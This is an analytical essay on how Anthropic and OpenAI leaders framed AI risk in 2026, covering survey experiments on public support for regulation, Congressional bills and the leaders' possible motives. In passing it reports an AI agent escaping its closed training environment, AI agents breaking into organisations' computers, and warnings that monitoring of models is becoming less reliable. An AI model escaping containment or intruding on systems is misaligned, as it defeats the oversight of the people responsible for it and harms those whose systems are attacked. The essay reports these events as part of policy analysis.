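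For the longer term, Amodei proposed that, for a much more capable new model's first 60 to 90 days, the law stop companies from using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic itself would start with 14 days. He wanted the wait to draw a line within AI's part in AI research, which he described as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, AI would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding.

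The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by how short the 14-day wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) roughly calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, six such waits would add 84 days, or less than three months. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow to 50. He now thought the offer was closer to 85, and that the driver should stop.

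Even 84 days probably overstates the delay. The wait applies only to the newest model, so researchers can keep working with the previous one. If the new model would make research twice as fast, a 14-day wait sets research back by only seven days, and six waits set it back by 42. By Häggström's method, the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the extra "year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September.

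Amodei never presented 14 days as enough. He called the wait an "experiment" and a "first small step", and wrote that he hoped to make such measures more formal over time. Even if a wait hardly slows anything, it can also be useful as a quarantine, because evaluators get a chance to find a fault before the model influences its successor. This seems to me the best argument for the wait, but two weeks is not long for finding faults either. OpenAI tested GPT-4, a far weaker model, for more than six months before releasing it.

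Häggström's deeper objection was that Amodei would accept the longer wait only if his competitors had to accept it too. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander had recently argued against one lab stopping alone, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin had argued against him. Häggström's principle is much less obvious to anyone who believes, as Amodei does, that the next company in line would be less careful. But that belief justifies continuing at almost any level of danger, as it did when Amodei used it in 2023.

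### OpenAI's limits without numbers

Altman and Brockman made a stronger promise. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Their reason was that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This was a change from "The Gentle Singularity", in which Altman planned to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and plentiful.

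They proposed two principles. The first is that labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that nobody should pass a capability threshold without first showing that safeguards are good enough. This resembles the licensing Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, but it doesn't include an agency to grant the licences.

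*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI's text did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, called the text a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company said this had "a real competitive cost". But the text would not have required the pause, and OpenAI also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

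The company suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. A shared number would at least let outsiders see whether a lab had passed a limit. But a limit on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which barely changed the score. It's also unclear what the score would mean "relative to people", since a model can predict text better than any person and still be worse at running a laboratory.

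Altman and Brockman did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already warned that such monitoring was becoming less reliable, so the first threshold may be close, and OpenAI's next model could reach it.

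## Whether the messages change what the public and legislators want

By the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were both asking for limits on AI, and most American voters had been telling pollsters since at least early 2025 that they wanted stricter rules. This doesn't show that either group persuaded the other. Since 2024 several teams have tested this kind of influence by giving randomly chosen groups different messages, mostly news stories and short texts written for the experiments.

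### Warnings of extinction

In 2023 critics such as Timnit Gebru argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Each participant read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

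People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. They thought these harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, in the second experiment but not in the third.

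This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't stop people from worrying about the other. But the critics also cared about where money, newspaper space and legislators' time went, and it is harder for a committee to hold two hearings at once than for a person to worry about two things. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance in their second experiment, but they don't report the result in the main text of their article.

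Content seems to matter more than wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either recommendation systems or the language models behind chatbots. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think", and others gave the same information without those terms. The human terms had little or no effect on readers' views about losing control of AI, safety testing or AI's effect on society. The views of another 97 people shifted substantially after they read published articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison with nuclear weapons.

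These results make it less likely that Amodei alarmed readers in September mainly by describing OpenAI's agents in human terms. The facts he reported probably mattered more. But Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation, and they think human-sounding language could still affect people who encounter it repeatedly.

A live talk can also change minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 percentage points among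 those who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

This is weak evidence about the wider public, because there was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience was also unusually worried before he began. When researchers asked AI experts much the same question in 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent.

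### From worry to wanting rules

A more worried person doesn't necessarily want more regulation, so the most useful experiments measure both. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans about AI and the environment. Before answering, some read a short text about how AI saves energy, others read that its energy use rivals that of whole nations, and a control group read neither.

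| Scale from −100 to 100 | Control group's average | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

Both texts changed beliefs roughly five times as much as they changed support for rules. The drop of 4.2 points may also be due to chance. If the positive text had no effect, a drop at least that large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time.

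In another American experiment, run in May 2024 with about 3,000 people, some participants read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. Those who read about the benefits became more supportive of developing AI, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, but thought it just as important for the federal government to regulate it. Those who read about the risks thought regulation slightly more important, by 0.21 points.

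*What governs attitudes towards AI*, which draws on a survey of 3,524 American adults, suggests one reason. The benefits people expected from AI affected their views on using it, but not their views on governing it. People can want to use a technology and also want it regulated, as most do with air travel.

Hopeful messages may even increase support for regulation. When researchers gave 1,200 Americans warnings about existential risk in different emotional tones, the fearful version raised people's sense of risk the most. The more hopeful version increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made people think that regulation would work. This is some evidence that gradualism could make people more supportive of rules by making the problem look manageable. But the hopeful version still included a warning that AI might destroy humanity, which Altman did not include in "The Gentle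 Singularity".

### Jobs and children before extinction

People can support a rule without doing anything to get it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction ranked last.

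This method measures how strongly people prefer each message relative to the others in the test. It does not show how many people a message would persuade or move to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also wanted to mobilise the public, and they recommended talking about everyday harms to create demand for rules that would cover the larger risks too. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

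If the ranking is right, Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs probably had more political effect than his warnings about rebellious AI. Altman's choice of what to reassure people about would also matter more than it appears to, because "The Intelligence Age" and "The Gentle Singularity" both discussed work more than extinction.

### Dates, rivals and speakers

The closest test of a gradualist message varied the predicted arrival date of AI that could replace workers in many professions. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told some that experts expected this AI in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for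 a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

Reading any of the three predictions made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. But UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a distant date reassured people.

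Menon and Zhang's results are evidence against the idea that telling people they have more time makes them want less from government. But Menon and Zhang asked about help for workers and limits on automation, not about testing dangerous models. They also gave people different timelines for AI's arrival, whereas Altman told his readers that the takeoff had already started and would feel manageable.

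There is much less evidence about messages on competition with China, even though company leaders use them often. GovAI's 2019 paper *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey experiment on the dangers of an arms race, and concludes that anyone who warns about those dangers has to explain the policy trade-offs. The paper predates ChatGPT, DeepSeek and most of the current debate.

Researchers also know little about whether it matters that a warning comes from the head of an AI company. Brodeur and colleagues credited each text to either a scientist or a journalist, and found that this made almost no difference. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains responses from 635 Chinese adults who received information about AI risk from different sources, including AI companies, but the survey asked about trust and fear rather than regulation.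 In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and independent journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. People who knew less about AI were more likely to rely on the companies, so an executive's reassurance may have the most effect on the people least able to check it.

### Who already wants regulation

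Support for AI regulation is high almost everywhere researchers have asked about it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On average, respondents in each country agreed that AI requires regulation, most strongly in China, Britain and the United States.

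Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. They varied the features of the proposals at random to measure how much each feature mattered. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

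People who saw AI as a high risk, and those who knew more about it, were more likely to want regulation. Trust in technology companies, trust in government and political ideology made no significant difference. If these patterns are causal, a leader might reduce demand for regulation by convincing people that AI is less dangerous, but not by getting them to trust the company more.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looked more closely at how such beliefs are related. Their data come from telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, though they present the work as evidence about European attitudes. They built a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict which others. About 90 per cent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Even among those who thought the EU's planned rules too strict, 73 per cent did,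 compared with 93 per cent of those who thought them not strict enough.

Fear that AI would become uncontrollable accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in views on how strict the EU's rules should be, but less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements at all. That makes sense, since nine in ten people already want them. A frightening or soothing essay may do more to change how strict people want the rules to be than whether they want any, and many polls measure only whether they want any. However, the network analysis can't show which belief came first.

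### American polls from 2023 to 2026

American polls show no sign that support for AI regulation fell in 2025, when Altman was telling senators and readers that light rules would be enough. Support should have fallen if such gradualist messages strongly affected the public, though few of the polls are comparable. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 per cent of Americans in 2023 thought AI was developing too fast. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and that a majority in April 2026 still did even if the rules might give China the lead. Most people in a national poll of April 2025 also wanted AI regulated, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article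 in the Cobb County Courier by the pollsters themselves.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in May 2026 that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. General attitudes to AI seem to have been fairly stable. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found a mixture of hope and worry similar to that in its 2022 survey.

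The wording of these questions matters, as Entman warned. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a poll commissioned by a group of artists and musicians whose work AI threatens. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found majority support for American leadership. Both results can be right, since people can want American leadership and strict rules at the same time, and rank them only when a poll makes them choose.

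It is unknown whether support rose after the leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, because none of these pollsters has published results for the same question from before and after that month. The leaders' forecasts haven't convinced everybody. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its staff and the public, and it published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. By then Altman and Amodei had spent years predicting AI of roughly the kind the staff expected, so most of the public had either not heard their predictions or not believed them.

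### Why a matching trend would prove little

Suppose a pollster finds that support for strict rules rose from 60 per cent in August 2026 to 68 per cent in October. This would not show that the leaders' September appeals caused the rise, because people were also hearing about AI agents that broke into companies' computers, higher electricity bills near data centres, lost jobs and an election campaign in which candidates talked about AI. The break-ins also prompted the leaders to speak, so they could have caused both the appeals and the rise in support, even if the appeals persuaded nobody.

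The pollster could learn more by comparing people who had heard the appeals with people who hadn't. If support rose by eight points in both groups, something else probably caused it. If it rose only among those who had heard them, the appeals are a more likely cause, but these people may follow the news more closely and so know more about the break-ins.

Ordinary polls would also miss most effects of the size found in experiments. If an essay lowered support for regulation by five percentage points among its readers, and one person in ten read it, average support would fall by half a point. With opinion about evenly divided, a pollster would need roughly 77,000 people in each of two polls to distinguish a change that small from chance. A flat trend in 2025 therefore can't rule out an effect on the people who read Altman.

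### Congress and the November elections

Legislators hear these messages more directly than voters do, and sometimes repeat them. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal read Altman's old warning about extinction aloud to him, and in 2025 Senator Cruz asked questions that drew out Altman's opposition to prior approval. Both senators found a quotation they could use, but that doesn't show that either changed his mind. Nobody seems to have systematically asked members of Congress or their aides what has changed their minds. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* covers only local officials, and only in 2022 and 2023.

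The November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, show what politicians thought voters cared about. According to the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Two of these subjects were the ones that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. Voters also sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Politicians and voters did not need an essay by a chief executive to take up these issues.

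Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favoured safety did well. These results may influence legislators more than the polls had, because members of Congress can ignore a popular opinion if nobody bases their vote on it. Trippenbach and colleagues point to a June 2025 survey of five countries in which people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They argue that lobbyists and officials have more influence over a subject when voters care little about it.

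By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although Republican leaders had by Toscano and Stone's count in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) twice failed to get Congress to pass federal preemption. The three proposals differ mainly in how much they would require:

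- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

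The MONITOR Act resembles the licence Altman requested in 2023 and had stopped requesting by 2025. The SAFE AI Act resembles what Amodei asked for in September and November 2026. Perhaps the leaders gave legislators these ideas, or at least made them respectable. But other people had proposed licences, inspections and limits too, and the summer's break-ins were an obvious reason to write a bill. As with regulatory capture, early drafts of the bills would be the best evidence of whether the leaders influenced them.

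Any of these bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, and the models could be far more capable by then.

### Do gradualist messages lower the demand for oversight?

An essay like "The Gentle Singularity" could weaken oversight through public opinion only if its readers felt safer, wanted weaker rules as a result and then put less pressure on legislators. Experiments with other texts support the first step, because hopeful articles made people more hopeful. The second step, from feeling safer to wanting weaker rules, looks doubtful. People who see less risk tend to want less regulation, but when researchers made people more optimistic, support for regulation fell slightly or not at all. Nobody has measured the third step, less pressure on legislators, for AI. It is inferred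 from how democratic politics usually works.

Nobody appears to have tested such an essay directly, either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes fairly close, because its participants read real writing about AI, including a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. But the participants were AI experts, and none of the texts was by the head of a frontier lab.

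The evidence so far suggests that one gradualist essay has at most a small effect on how much regulation the public wants. Three weeks after Altman published his, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to protect state AI laws, which suggests that calm words did not stop legislators from resisting the industry. Gradualism could still matter in two ways. First, Altman could have used his essay to give a warning, and warnings do seem to raise support for rules. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people who read the negative text and those who read the positive one differed by nearly ten points on the 200-point scale, about twice the effect of either text alone. Second, legislators and their staff may respond differently from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs prioritized safety over innovation less than others did, and such people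 are more likely to read a chief executive's blog.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read "The Gentle Singularity", "The Adolescence of Technology" or an unrelated article, and tell only half of them who wrote it. They could then ask whether the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and ask again a month later. If 65 per cent of the control group said yes, a study with about 1,400 people in each group being compared would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference. Congressional aides would be harder to recruit in such numbers, but their answers would probably matter more.

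## Why leaders describe the risk as they do

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei keep writing essays, though a single one probably changes few people's minds about regulation. Commentators have suggested at least seven reasons why leaders describe the risk as they do, and several could apply to the same person. A leader can believe a warning, notice that it helps to sell shares, and be glad that it pleases the staff. Different leaders may also have different reasons.

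### Seven explanations

The simplest explanation is that the leaders mean what they say and change it when they see new results. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the best case for this. He first cites a 2024 survey of people with nothing to sell, 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also shows that Amodei was worried long before he had a company. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI companies and hoped they would cooperate. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of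 labs could work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money.

The survey shows that the fear is common among experts, but it can't show whether any particular executive feels it. The dates are better evidence, because by 2017 Amodei already favoured roughly the remedy he proposed in September 2026. But they are evidence about only one man. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November 2026 text on keeping people in control, but he had other priorities in 2017, if Hedley remembers correctly.

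Warnings about AI can also help to sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that if AI can wipe out civilisation, customers will believe it can deal with their emails, and investors will see what their money is paying for. The timing fits this argument, since Amodei called for a slowdown six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. But when Serazio, a communication professor, studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, he found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. So when AI companies pay to reach customers, they seem to promote convenience, though fear might still impress investors. Serazio adds that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. If nobody does, the sales are a side effect and don't explain why the leaders give the warnings.

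Critics on the left and right suspect the leaders of wanting rules that hurt competitors. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson, in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. That precedent fits the licensing Altman requested in 2023 better than Anthropic's plan of June 2026, which did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. The strongest evidence against Amodei comes from Karpf, who believes Amodei is sincere but argues that everything he proposed in September would benefit Anthropic, which already did the testing and auditing it wanted the government to require of others.

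Other critics think extinction is a distraction from harms that AI already causes. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives respond to evidence of harm by drawing attention to future threats, whereas tobacco companies asked for more research. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' statement about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in America. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) similarly calls the environmental damage AI companies do a greater threat than rogue AI.

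Von der Leyen's speech is decent evidence that the warnings reached politicians. But if executives meant to weaken the AI Act, they failed in 2023, because the December agreement subjected makers of general-purpose models to duties that OpenAI had tried to avoid.

Fewer commentators discuss the possibility that leaders describe the risk as they do to retain staff, though some of the evidence comes from Amodei. In his November essay he wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of its responsible practices. Karpf notes that competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, so a disappointed researcher can easily leave. Amodei also published his September essay soon after the employees' petition on pacing AI, and four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

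Leaders might also tell whoever holds power what they want to hear. The best evidence is Altman's change in position between 2023, when senators of both parties liked the idea of a new agency, and 2025, when the Trump administration did not. A smaller example came in September 2026, when technology leaders met President Trump at the White House and agreed to a voluntary accord, six days after Altman had asked the UN Security Council for international standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny, while the White House considered making the accord binding. But a company that signs a weak accord may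 still want a stricter law, and two months later Altman and Amodei were both asking for more than the accord required.

Finally, leaders may want to protect themselves from blame. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, reports that after AI company staff posted warnings that September, journalists asked whether the companies had committed "crimes against humanity". Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, declined to comment. Warnings help a company against investors who say nobody told them, but a victim's lawyer could use the same words to show that the company foresaw the harm and continued anyway.

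### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to compare if each includes a prediction of when a leader would speak, to whom, and what the leader would ask for.

| Explanation | When | To whom | What remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Before there is money in it, and after new technical results | Everyone, in private as well as public | Rules that bind the speaker too |
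| Advertising | Before product launches and share sales | Customers and investors | None that delays the product |
| Burdening rivals | While legislators are drafting rules | Legislators | Duties the speaker already meets |
| Distraction | When present harms threaten to bring regulation | Legislators and journalists | Rules for future models only |
| Keeping staff | After petitions and resignations | Employees and recruits | Visible safety commitments |
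| Adapting to power | After elections and changes of government | Whoever governs | Whatever they already favour |
| Protection from blame | After accidents and before a share sale | Investors, regulators and courts | Disclosure and shared responsibility |

In the table below, an entry under "fits badly" means that the event is surprising if that explanation is the main one.

| Date | What happened | Fits well | Fits badly |
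|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, months before OpenAI launches | Sincere belief | Distraction; burdening rivals |
| May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate to license future models, after OpenAI lobbied against strict rules for its existing ones in Brussels | Distraction; burdening rivals; adapting to power | Advertising |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis sign the extinction statement | Sincere belief; advertising; distraction | Burdening rivals, since it names no rule |
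| September 2024 | Altman publishes the hopeful "The Intelligence Age" as OpenAI raises money | Advertising AI's benefits | Advertising through fear |
| May 2025 | Altman no longer asks for a licence | Adapting to power | Burdening rivals |
| June 2025 | Amodei opposes the ten-year ban on state AI laws | Sincere belief | Adapting to power |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms and loses federal business | Sincere belief; keeping staff | Adapting to power |
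| June 2026 | Amodei asks for compulsory testing after seeing what Mythos can do | Sincere belief; burdening rivals; advertising | Distraction, since he stresses a present danger |
| September 2026 | Leaders of four labs back a slowdown after the break-ins | Sincere belief; keeping staff; advertising; protection from blame | Adapting to power |
| November 2026 | Amodei accepts federal rules, state rules and lawsuits together, and delays a model | Sincere belief; keeping staff | Burdening rivals |

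Sincere belief best explains Amodei's record, mainly because he twice took positions that the government of the day disliked. Altman's record is more mixed. His 2015 warning is hard to explain as anything but sincere belief, although he was about to start a company that would need money and talent. Adapting to those in power best explains his 2025 testimony, since he cited no new technical result that made a licence unnecessary.

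The desire to avoid blame does not explain the essays well. Leaders trying to protect themselves from blame would save their worst warnings for investors, but Amodei's September essay was more alarming than Anthropic's prospectus.

### Where the explanations cannot be separated

The best apparent evidence that the leaders are sincere is that they changed their message in September 2026, soon after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, but other motives could also explain the timing. In his essay that month, Amodei gave one of the break-ins as a reason for changing his mind. The break-ins also frightened employees and came shortly before Anthropic sold its shares, so a leader who feared resignations or was advertising to investors would probably have spoken then too.

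Sincere belief and the wish to burden rivals also lead to similar proposals. A company that adopts a safety practice because it thinks the practice necessary will want every company to adopt it, and a law requiring it will burden that company less than its competitors. We would therefore expect Amodei's proposals to suit Anthropic, as Karpf observes they do, under either motive. It would be more informative to see whether Anthropic supports rules it does not yet meet. In November Amodei supported such a rule to some extent, since the waiting period he wanted the law to require for new models was at least four times as long as the one Anthropic would start with.

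It is hard to tell whether Altman changed his position on licences because of what he had learned or to suit those in power. By 2025 OpenAI had released several more models without a catastrophe, which might have convinced an honest person that licences could wait. Trump had also returned to office. Altman's testimony does not show which mattered more, though his private messages from that spring might.

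Some explanations can also fit almost any evidence. The calls for a slowdown annoyed Trump, which seems to rule out the explanation that leaders adapt their message to those in power, unless the companies were preparing for a Democratic victory in the November elections. Altman's hopeful essay of 2024 and his darker speech of 2026 both came when OpenAI wanted money from investors. If hope and fear both count as advertising, no essay could be evidence against that explanation.

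### Lovely's argument against an industry-wide plot

Most heads of the largest technology companies had not warned of extinction by late 2024, which is evidence against the idea that such warnings help the industry. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and the journalist Garrison Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only current head of one who had said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had told an interviewer in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. When asked about extinction, Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but did not answer the question.

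The leaders who had warned of extinction became more cheerful as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "it's going to be great". Lovely thinks pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators explains much of this change. An employee at a leading lab, who had discussed the matter privately with many of the people involved, told Lovely that these people were usually genuinely concerned.

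One reply is that these firms had different interests. Amazon and Apple had other things to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic each depended on one expensive technology and needed investors to believe it would change the world. Lovely's evidence is therefore strong against an industry-wide plot but much weaker against a strategy shared by a few labs. Lovely partly agrees, and thinks OpenAI gained the most from the excitement that extinction talk created.

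Another reply is that Altman behaved as a cynical leader would, talking about extinction while he needed attention and recruits, then dropping the subject when it started to attract regulators. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why he started talking about the danger again in 2026, when regulation had become more likely.

Several companies could arrive at the same message about risk without coordinating, because each found it useful. Kayser-Bril jokes about a secret meeting of AI executives in the spring of 2023, like the one tobacco executives held in 1953, but thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the message worked.

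Lovely's pattern had also weakened by September 2026, when Nadella agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Perhaps the break-ins changed Nadella's mind, or perhaps disagreeing had become awkward.

### What the Associated Press asked the companies

On 27 September 2026 the Associated Press published an article that examined what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. The fullest version is ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. The agency also reported that the companies had treated Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders just before they needed to raise money on the stock market.

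Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that the companies were "once again" talking about existential risk while giving less priority to existing dangers. She gave the example of military AI, which she said people were already using to kill.

In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that large AI companies are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors, chipmakers and technology partners, which makes it harder for small competitors to grow. On this view, presenting itself as safe can give a company an advantage over rivals without any new law.

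An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is true, but it doesn't address what the company might gain, and Anthropic also spent part of those years asking California to weaken a safety bill. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training and told the agency that the public wanted reassurance about safety, and that this started with what companies did themselves. Her answer is more useful because she cites something OpenAI did, but it could also support the suspicion that the companies prefer to oversee themselves.

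Shoker's criticism fits Anthropic less well than it fits the industry in general. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, both present concerns. Amodei's September essay centred on hacking, another subject that the agency thought extinction talk drew attention away from. The criticism is stronger on data centres, because none of Altman's or Amodei's main texts treats their effect on the environment as a central problem.

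### Cheap words and costly acts

Leaders' actions are better evidence than their words when the actions require a sacrifice, because an insincere leader has less reason to make one. Suppose a sincere leader has a 90 per cent chance of signing a statement about extinction, and an insincere one has an 80 per cent chance because signing requires no sacrifice. Someone who starts out undecided should then be only 53 per cent confident that a leader who signs is sincere.

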